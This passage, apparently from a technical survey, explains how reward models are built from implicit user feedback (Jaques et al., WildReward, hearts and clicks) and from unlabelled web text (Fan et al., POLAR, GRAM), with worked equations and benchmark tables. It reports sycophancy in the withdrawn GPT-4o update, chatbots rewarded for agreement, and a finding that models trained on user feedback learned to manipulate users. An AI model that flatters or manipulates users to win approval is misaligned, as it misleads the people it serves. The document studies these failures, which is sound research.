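- *Change of sentiment.* This depends on whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one.
- *Conversation length.* In a conversation of $N$ messages, message $n$ gets $\gamma^{N-n}N$, where $\gamma$ is below 1.
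- *Words elicited.* This is the number of words in the user's response.
- *Laughter.* This counts how often "ha" occurs in the user's response.
- *Similarity.* A network turns the user's message and the chatbot's reply into vectors, and the signal is higher the closer they are.
- *Questions.* A reply gets 0.5 for containing a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark.

Only the first five signals measure how the user reacted. Similarity compares the reply with the message it answers, and the question signal depends only on the reply. The length signal is large only for the last few replies in a conversation. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the discount used elsewhere in training, the ninth message of a ten-message conversation gets 5 and the first gets 0.02.

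The sentiment signal needed no ratings of replies, but DeepMoji did learn from labels that people had already supplied, the emoji in a very large number of tweets. It was trained to predict which emoji each writer had used. The researchers then set the emoji weights by hand after seeing how DeepMoji performed on online chats.

### The KL penalty

Jaques and colleagues trained only on the stored conversations, because a chatbot that learns live from strangers can pick up bad behaviour before anyone notices. The chatbot learns to estimate how much future reward each possible next word will bring. It chooses from 20,000 words, and most choices never occur in the data, so many estimates are little better than guesses. Taking the word with the highest estimate then favours words whose estimates are too high, as in best-of-$n$ selection.

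Their main remedy was a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting chatbot, which had already learned to write from film dialogue and Reddit. Training maximises

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q \,\|\, p], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\big(\log q(\tau) - \log p(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training produces it, and $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting chatbot produces it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two chatbots behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant $c$, which was 2, sets how much reward is needed to justify a given divergence.

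For a single word $a$ after the text $s$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{r(s, a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. The middle term penalises words that the starting chatbot would rarely use. The last term favours spreading probability over several words, which counteracts the collapse into a single reply that Deriu and colleagues later saw with BlenderBot.

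If the rewards are known exactly, the best policy has a simple form:

$$q^*(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/c}$$

Suppose a user has just reached the coast by train, and the chatbot has three possible replies. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | $p$ | $r$ | $p\,e^{r/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so happy for you!" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.136 |
| "Which train did you take?" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |
| "You are so good for you" | 0.000001 | 4 | 0.0000074 |

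Without the penalty, the chatbot would always choose the nonsense, which has the highest reward. With it, the cheerful reply becomes 2.7 times as probable as the question and is still about 18,000 times as probable as the nonsense. The penalty keeps the text realistic but doesn't correct errors in the reward.

The trained chatbots behaved much like this example. Without the penalty, one asked a question in every message and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible sentences that were more cheerful and polite than before.

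### Happier users, lower ratings

To find out which signals were useful, Jaques and colleagues trained a separate chatbot on each. One chatbot learned from the upvotes and downvotes that website users could give individual replies. Ninety crowd workers talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 45,179 pairs and 80 workers. This time they started with 30 candidate signals and kept the eight that best matched the users' votes. They dropped conversation length because upvoted replies didn't score higher on it.

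The table gives the sum of the five ratings, which can range from 5 to 35. The 95% margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.3 points.

| Reward used in training | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting chatbot) | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Chatbot asks questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Words elicited | 13.70 | |
| Change of sentiment | 13.60 | |
| Conversation length | 13.57 | |
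| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Little repetition by the chatbot | | 15.48 |
| Word overlap with the user's message | | 14.60 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | | 12.05 |

In 2019, rewarding user sentiment produced the best chatbot, clearly better than rewarding votes. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals scale better because people rarely bother to vote. In 2020, however, sentiment and votes performed practically equally well, and the best reward was for avoiding repetition, which doesn't depend on the user's response. Still, a sentiment reward that only matches votes would be useful, because nobody would have to press a button.

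The first row is a bigger problem, because no reward produced a chatbot that people rated above the starting one. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, training didn't raise the quality ratings. The 18.59 comes from the appendix of the 2020 paper, which repeats the 2019 ratings and adds the starting chatbot's.

In 2020, the chatbots trained on all eight signals together drew more positive sentiment and laughter from users than the starting chatbot did, but their total ratings were only 12.18 and 11.30 (for two versions of the algorithm), compared with 16.03 for the starting chatbot. Diversity fell most, from 4.05 to 2.65 and 2.30. Although 30% of the reward's weight was on avoiding repetition, these chatbots repeated themselves more than the starting chatbot did. Jaques and colleagues suspect that there was too little stored data and that the chatbots kept returning to a narrow range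 of conversations that had earned high rewards. If so, better rewards alone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because it came partly from the learning method.

The 2019 paper had already called maximising these rewards "not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality". Its evidence was weak, because it compared versions of the algorithm whose ratings differed by less than the margin of error. The comparison with the starting chatbot is much stronger evidence.

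### How WildReward turns follow-ups into labels

Seven years later, millions of conversations with language models have been stored, and other language models can process them. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models from people who shared their logs in return for free access. They kept the English and Chinese conversations and removed, among other things, requests that needed images, tools or outside documents.

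In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. To get usable labels, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. The open language model gpt-oss-120b reads each follow-up and assigns one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. When in doubt, it is meant to choose neutral.
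2. A program relabels a neutral case as positive if the user was positive about a similar request within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
3. The same language model looks for users who complained because the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request. This corrected about 572 labels.
4. The researchers discard the remaining neutral cases, which leaves about 186,000 examples.

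Some of these labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgement rather than the user's. If the user's message is unclear, the prompt for step 1 allows the model to assess the chatbot's reply itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. It is unclear how often this happened, but it may have been common among the positive examples. According to the paper, step 2 enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies a final total of about 55,000 positive examples, or three in ten. In the first sample, only about one opinion in 18 was positive. The broader category of positive engagement must explain some of the increase, and the model's own judgements may explain the rest.

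The description "without preference pairs" is accurate, but every training example still has a label. Nobody paid people to compare replies. A language model assigned most of the labels, and that model has probably learned from human preferences itself, as most current chatbots have. The 2019 reward comes closer to using no labels, since neither people nor a language model judged the replies for it. But two of the networks behind it had learned from other kinds of labels. DeepMoji learned from the emoji in tweets, and the network that measures similarity learned from labelled sentences.

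### Learning from ordered levels

With neutral removed, the four remaining levels become scores from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). WildReward learns them by *ordinal regression*, which uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each example $x$, consisting of the conversation so far, the user's request and the reply, the network estimates three probabilities: that the level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of three cross-entropies:

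$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[ \mathbb{I}(y > k) \log P(y > k \mid x) + \big(1 - \mathbb{I}(y > k)\big) \log\big(1 - P(y > k \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is the expected level:

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is 2.5. If the true level is 3, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.90$, mostly from uncertainty about whether the user was satisfied at all.

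Peng and colleagues trained two versions of WildReward, from the language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and compared them with eight reward models that had mostly learned from preference pairs. The table shows how often each picked the better reply, in percent. ArmoRM is a reward model about the same size as the larger WildReward.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | ArmoRM-8B | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
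| RewardBench | 86.0 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 80.4 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 59.7 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on the two benchmarks that test factual accuracy most directly. The hard level of RM-Bench compares a correct reply with a wrong one written in a more attractive style. Peng and colleagues attribute the result to users' complaints about long but wrong answers. Another possible reason is that WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer language model than the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and InternLM2 models its competitors build on. A comparison with a version of Qwen3 trained on ordinary preference pairs would have shown how much the user feedback contributed.

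The benchmarks also show that a few labels can strongly affect such a reward. With the 572 corrections in step 3, which affect 0.3% of the data, the smaller WildReward scored a proper refusal of a harmful request above the alternative 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the paper doesn't discuss.

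### Training a chatbot with WildReward

To test WildReward in practice, Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current version of the model wrote eight replies, and WildReward scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. This stage therefore does use preference pairs, but they come from WildReward's scores.

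| Benchmark | Before training | With ArmoRM | With WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Alpaca Eval 2.0 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena Hard | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

Unlike the chatbots of 2019 and 2020, this one improved on its starting point, and some of the improvement was on tasks with checkable answers. This result is the best evidence so far that reactions in stored conversations can produce a useful reward. The largest gains are on Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard, where GPT-4o-mini judged which reply was better, so they don't show that people would notice an improvement. When the researchers used only pairs from the original chatbot, instead of generating new ones during training,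 the average rose by just 0.5. Llama 3.1 had also learned from many preference pairs before this experiment, so human preferences also shaped the final chatbot.

### What a follow-up message leaves out

A request for changes doesn't always mean that the reply was bad. Someone who asks for labels on the y-axis may not have mentioned them before. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a strong language model rewrite replies using such feedback, and also answer the original requests from scratch. An automatic scorer preferred the rewritten version 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% when also given the feedback. A reward model trained on this feedback would give the first reply a lower score for omitting something the user hadn't yet asked for.

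Reading the feedback correctly is also difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini label the same messages. The model matched their labels 55% of the time when it only had to choose between positive, negative and no feedback. Newer models may do better, and Peng and colleagues found little noise in the 100 examples they checked by hand.

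Signals other than text are also incomplete. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied clicks, copies and skips. A user who doesn't copy a reply may still have liked it, so there are no certain negative examples, and users copy some kinds of reply more than others regardless of quality. They propose a statistical correction for both problems. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, so they contain information that the text of the reply doesn't.

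### Users also reward agreement

The main confound is that users may approve of a reply because it agrees with them. If someone presents a business plan with a serious flaw, they may thank a model that replies "What a great idea!" and argue with one that points out the flaw. WildReward would then label the flattering reply level 4 and the honest one level 1 or 2. Its pipeline adjusts for users who resent a justified refusal, but not for users who resent a justified correction.

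Jaques and colleagues saw an early form of this. Their chatbots became so cheerful and supportive that the researchers started counting phrases such as "you're right" and "that's a good idea". These phrases can be kind and appropriate, but rewarding a chatbot for pleasing people encourages it to use them even when the user is wrong.

Praise can also follow replies that a developer would want to prevent. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that requests followed by positive feedback in the WildChat and LMSYS collections were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised the model for complying with an improper request, and some did so to encourage it to produce harmful text.

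### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a chatbot pleasing its users too much involves explicit feedback. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

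OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small increase in the weight of user feedback can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main reward gives the honest reply 1 point more than the flattering one, and user feedback gives the flattering one 3 points more. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.2.

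The episode is relevant because both kinds of reward depend on whether the user was pleased. But it is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from follow-up messages, since pressing a button is a deliberate rating. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons.

The usual checks also failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether users like a chatbot is unlikely to reveal that they like it for the wrong reasons. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead.

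### Do the remedies work?

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account reports how well these measures worked.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives better numbers on balancing user approval against other rewards. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart from the user. Across ten chatbots, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. They then trained new chatbots on a weighted mixture of rewards: 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts.

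In live tests, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell slightly at 0.1 and more at 0.3, while the safety score fell by a similar amount at both. Balancing therefore limited these declines but did not prevent them, even though the training also included a KL penalty. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot kept adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which is understandable because users often give a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note.

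Tests for sycophancy may miss some of the harm from training on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that language models trained this way learned to manipulate users, but often didn't score much higher on standard sycophancy tests.

Replacing users with an automatic judge may not help either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model more sycophantic if the judge's instructions treat validation, deference or fewer corrections as signs of support and courtesy.

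## Reward models trained on web text without preference labels

A reward learned from web pages uses no human reactions, so it doesn't depend on whether a user felt flattered. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, applied RUBER's idea of telling real replies from random ones to web pages about mathematics instead of conversations. They split each passage in two and trained a language model to score the first part's true continuation above continuations from other passages.

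### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that people choose it over answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. An answer of strength 3 would win three times out of four against one of strength 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how this leads to the usual training loss. With $p_i = e^{s_i}$, the probability becomes

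$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices, so the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, the same pairwise logistic loss as in the section on random negatives.

Fan and colleagues let the web pages supply the choices. A batch contains $B$ passages, each with a beginning and a continuation. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ after beginning $i$, the loss is

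$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \log \sigma(s_{ii} - s_{ij})$$

This example uses invented scores for a batch of two passages, one about the height of a room and one about the path of a light ray.

| Beginning | Continuation about the room | Continuation about light |
|---|---|---|
| Room | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Light | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the first row, the true continuation scores 1.5 higher, so the loss is $-\ln \sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$. In the second it scores only 0.2 higher, and the loss is 0.60. The batch loss is the average, 0.40. The second row has more influence on the next update because the model gives its true continuation a probability of only 55%, compared with 82% in the first row.

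Larger batches provide many more comparisons. Two passages give two, and 32 passages give $32 \times 31 = 992$.

The loss stays the same if every score in a row rises by 10, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Fan and colleagues therefore add a *centring* term, which keeps the scores close to zero by penalising their squares.

### Seven thousand passages of mathematics

Fan and colleagues trained each model on 11 million tokens from one of two collections of mathematical web pages, FineMath or InfiMM-WebMath. They joined the pages into one long text and cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 tokens of each passage as the beginning and the other 1,024 as the continuation. This makes about 7,200 passages, or some 220 updates with 32 passages each if training uses each passage once.

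Many of the rejected continuations come from the same web page as the beginning. One FineMath page has a problem about finding the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a 56-foot diagonal, followed by similar problems about boxes of other sizes. If the rejected continuation is about another box, the model can't rule it out by topic alone and has to use details such as the numbers.

Fan and colleagues think these harder negatives explain why cutting passages mid-sentence helped. When they cut only at the ends of sentences, their procedure discarded much of the text, the passages in a batch had less in common, and the gains were far smaller.

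The reward models started from four language models. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B are *base models*, trained only to predict text. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are *instruction-tuned*, meaning their developers had trained them further to answer requests.

### Gains in mathematics, safety and other categories

A reward-model benchmark consists of prompts with several answers, one of which is known to be better. A model's result is the share of prompts for which it scores that answer highest. RewardBench 1 offers two answers per prompt and covers chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. RewardBench 2 normally offers four, so guessing gives about 25% instead of 50%. It covers mathematics, factual accuracy, following precise instructions, keeping to the question, safety, and questions with several good answers.

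The table gives the scores after training, in percent. The ranks are among the models of similar size that Fan and colleagues list.

| Starting model | RewardBench 1 | Rank | RewardBench 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 3 of 4 | 33.2 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 4 of 9 | 36.2 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 3 of 9 | 46.2 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 18 of 47 | 57.0 | 5 of 11 |

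Fan and colleagues call these results competitive and note that every model is in the top ten of its group on RewardBench 2, but the groups have only 4 to 12 models, so a top-ten rank is easy to reach. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its 3B version scores 74.7 on RewardBench 2, about twice the score of the Llama model of the same size. But some older reward models do worse than the web-trained ones, including a 3B model trained on human preferences that scores 25.0.

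The results by category are for Llama-3.2-3B on RewardBench 2. They are gains, in percentage points, over the same model with an untrained output layer.

| Training | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 passages per batch | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 passages per batch | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| 32 passages per batch | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Cut only at ends of sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

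With 32 passages per batch, the gain in mathematics was more than twice the gain in the "other" category, which is the closest to ordinary chat. Mathematics kept improving as the batches grew, while the remaining categories stopped improving at 16 passages per batch.

All these figures are the highest values reached during training. In the last row, the average gain is smaller than the gain in every category, which is only possible if the categories peaked at different times. So no single trained model had all those gains. Picking the peaks on the benchmark itself also makes the gains look larger.

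The gain in mathematics is plausible even though the model never learned which solutions were correct. A wrong solution is often inconsistent with the problem, for example because it uses a number that the problem doesn't contain, and a scorer trained on continuations can detect that.

The gain in safety is harder to explain, because pages about mathematics contain few refusals of dangerous requests. The scorer may have learned to recognise, in general, whether an answer fits a request. It may also favour a length or style that happens to match the correct answers to the safety questions. Li and colleagues found a clear case of this in their caption scorers. On a benchmark category for safety and bias, a scorer built on a 2B model was right 99.8% of the time, while one built on an 8B model with the same kind of training was right 18.7% of the time. Scores rose with answer length for one scorer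 and fell for the other. Testing the scorer of Fan and colleagues on answers of equal length would show whether its safety gain has a similar cause.

### Choosing answers and training on the reward

Fan and colleagues used their scorers for best-of-$n$ selection with up to 32 answers from chatbots of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters. The tasks were GSM8K and MATH-500, which are both in mathematics; IFEval, which tests whether a chatbot follows exact instructions; and ToxiGen, where the chatbot has to say whether a statement is hateful. A good result on ToxiGen therefore doesn't show that the scorer prefers harmless replies.

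The scorer based on Llama-3.2-3B helped the smallest chatbot little or not at all but clearly helped the larger ones. The scorer based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave larger gains. In several cases on MATH-500 and ToxiGen, it beat at least one of two Skywork models, although the Skywork models did better in most settings. These comparisons use the best accuracy at any $n$, so they would not show whether a scorer gets worse as $n$ grows.

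With the centring term, accuracy on GSM8K with the 8B chatbot rose with $n$ and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small $n$ and eventually fell below that of random choice. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt can't change which is highest, so centring must help in some other way. Fan and colleagues suggest that it reduces the number of answers that get extremely high scores for no good reason.

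They also trained two chatbots by reinforcement learning. For each problem the chatbot writes eight answers, and the scorer's reward for each becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable. The training also includes a KL penalty. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The "untrained scorer" is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random weights in its output layer.

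| Source of the reward | 3B chatbot, MATH | 3B chatbot, GSM8K | 8B chatbot, MATH | 8B chatbot, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained scorer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-trained scorer | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained scorer's results are close to those of the supervised scorers, except on MATH with the 8B chatbot. But web training doesn't account for all of its gain, because an untrained scorer, which had learned nothing about rewards, also improves results (second row). On MATH with the 3B chatbot, accuracy rose by 15.2 points with the web-trained scorer and by 13.1 points with the untrained one. In the other three columns, the untrained scorer achieves between 30% and 68% of the web-trained scorer's gain.

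The web-trained scorer leads the untrained one by 2.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points. It would lead in all four comparisons by chance one time in 16, so the web text probably helped, though less than a comparison with the first row suggests. The trained chatbots also have an advantage over the first row because each of their figures is the best of five epochs.

It is surprising that a random reward improves mathematics, but the limit of 512 tokens per answer might explain it. A random scorer that happens to give higher scores to short, finished answers would train the chatbot to reach its result before the limit, which raises accuracy without improving its reasoning.

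### POLAR compares a reply with a reference

Web pages contain the text that follows a passage, but seldom two answers to the same question. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses replies written by language models. Its method, POLAR (policy discriminative learning), trains a scorer to recognise whether two replies come from the same policy.

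Suppose one model gives two answers to a prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another model gives the answer $b$. The scorer sees the prompt and $a_1$, and must score $a_2$ higher than $b$. No one has to judge which model is better, because the program that collects the replies records which model wrote each one.

A scorer with this training alone can recognise similar authorship but not which differences people care about. Dou and colleagues therefore train POLAR further on replies that people have ranked. To score a new reply, POLAR also needs a reference reply that demonstrates the desired behaviour, and the reward measures how well the two match.

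The calculation for random negatives applies here too. If the other model is a random choice from a large pool, an ideal scorer after pre-training gives reply $r$ to prompt $c$ with reference $g$ the score

$$s^*(c, g, r) = \log p(r \mid c, g) - \log p(r \mid c)$$

where $p(r \mid c, g)$ is the probability that the author of $g$ would also write $r$. Suppose half the models in the pool get a certain problem right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and that there is only one common wrong answer. If the reference is right, its author probably belongs to the better half, and the chance that this author's next answer is right rises from 60% to 75%. A right answer then scores $\ln(0.75/0.60) \approx 0.22$ and a wrong one $\ln(0.25/0.40) \approx -0.47$. If the reference is wrong, the right answer scores −0.47 and the wrong one 0.45, so a bad reference reverses the reward.

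The 7B version of POLAR agreed with preferences on 81.0% of science and technology (STEM) tasks and 85.5% of creative writing tasks, while the best competing reward models reached 54.8% and 57.9%. These figures compare separate models, so they don't show how much pre-training improved POLAR's own accuracy. In STEM, a reference may also contain the correct result, which turns part of the task into checking whether two answers match.

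Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5 to 70.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.7 points higher with POLAR than with a conventional reward model of 72 billion parameters. These results are strong evidence for combining pre-training, ranked replies and references, but they are little evidence of what unlabelled text could do without the ranked replies and references.

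### Adding preference labels later

Unlabelled text may be most useful as preparation for learning from preferences. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, first trained a model to write two different answers to each prompt, then trained it on labelled pairs to pick the better one. The model can't learn which answer is better in the first stage, because the order of the two is arbitrary. Still, the 8B version beat two standard reward models trained on the same labelled data by 11.0 and 5.1 points on RewardBench. Part of this gain comes from label smoothing, a change to the second stage that makes the model less certain of each label.

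Fan and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same mixture of preference datasets and recorded the gains on RewardBench 2.

| Version before preference training | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Base model, then web mathematics | 21.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

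Training on web text first hardly changed how much the model then learned about mathematics from preference data, but it tripled the gain in safety, which slightly exceeded the instruction-tuned model's. The 11 million tokens of mathematical web text apparently prepared the model to learn about refusals. The most likely reason is that it had already learned to give one score to a prompt and answer together, and the preference data could then teach it what the score should mean. In the "other" group, instruction tuning remained much more useful.

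Combining the two kinds of data is affordable, at least if a language model provides the labels. Fan and colleagues estimate that generating the answers in ten well-known preference datasets would cost about $3,700 with GPT-4o and labelling them another $2,000. Together, that is about 0.7 cents for each of 849,000 pairs. Human labels cost much more, at $0.15 per rating in earlier studies, so training on plain text could save the most money where it replaces them.

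### Two scorers with the same benchmark result

A developer choosing between two label-free scorers would probably compare them on a benchmark. Li and colleagues tested this method in the same experiments that showed mismatched captions to be poor negatives. The experiments used images and captions, so the results apply to dialogue only by analogy.

Li and colleagues' scorer leaves the language model Qwen3-VL unchanged. It averages the values from one of the model's layers over the answer and takes a weighted sum. Training sets only the weights in this sum, 2,048 of them for the smallest model. The training used no preference labels, but Li and colleagues did use a labelled benchmark to choose the layer. For the 4B model, the chosen layer was 5.8 points better than the last one.

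Two scorers learned from different kinds of edited captions, with 15,000 pairs each. CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text fits a picture, divided the edits into those that reduced the fit a lot and those that hardly affected it. On the benchmark used for development, the two scorers were nearly equal, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On a second benchmark, one scorer was right on 72.0% of the questions about hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture) and the other on 78.4%. The scorer that did worse on hallucination did better on reasoning, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

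Benchmark results did not predict success in best-of-16 selection either. On one set of hard questions, the chatbot's most common answer was wrong 32% of the time. Selecting answers with the scorer built on the 2B model beat taking the most common answer by 10.8 points. The scorer built on the 8B model does better on the benchmarks' main categories, but selecting with it gave a gain of 7.2 points. On two easier sets of questions, taking the most common answer did better than selecting with the scorers, by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

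Training on the chatbot's own mistakes worked better for captions. Li and colleagues used automatic checks to sort its outputs into right and wrong ones, then trained a scorer on 3,462 such pairs. Selecting captions with this scorer reduced the share that mention absent objects by 5.1 percentage points. Its accuracy on the second benchmark was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the scorers trained on edits, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would have rejected the scorer that helped captions most. However, the same check for absent objects was used both to supply training labels and to measure the result, so the captions may not be more accurate in other respects.

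### How much the starting model already knew

Both kinds of training probably taught a model to express as a score what it could already distinguish, since about 7,200 passages are hardly enough to teach a model mathematics and 2,048 weights can't hold much knowledge about pictures.

The starting model also made a bigger difference than the web text. After the same training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 10 points higher on RewardBench 2 than Llama-3.2-3B, whereas the training raised the Llama model's average by at most 7.7. Instruction-tuned models have learned from examples of good answers and usually from human preferences, so the Qwen model probably learned some of what people like from its instruction tuning. The comparison can't show how much, because the two models also come from different companies and learned from different text.

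The Llama results test the effect of unlabelled text more cleanly because those models had no instruction tuning. On RewardBench 2, the 3B model's score rose from below 30%, close to guessing, to 36.2%. The improvement is real, but the score is still far below the supervised model's 74.7%.

An untrained output layer is a poor measure of how well the starting model could already pick the better answer. Reversing the sign of all the layer's random weights reverses every comparison, so a layer that is right on 60% of pairs is as likely as one that is right on 40%. Random layers therefore average 50%, even if the model underneath could identify every better answer. The control used by Fan and colleagues shows how much training improved the score, but not what the starting model could already do.

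Li and colleagues also had the models judge answers without training a scorer, both by log-likelihood and by prompting them to pick the better answer. On the second benchmark, the 8B model's log-likelihood was right 54.2% of the time and the trained scorer 68.2%, which suggests that training added a lot. But on the hard questions, selecting answers by log-likelihood beat choosing the most common answer by 9.2 points, a gain between those of the two trained scorers. On a third benchmark, the 32B model was right 64.6% of the time when prompted to compare answers in words, against 59.9% for the scorer trained on its internal values. The scorer takes less compute to run, but here it recovered less of the model's existing ability to judge answers than prompting did.

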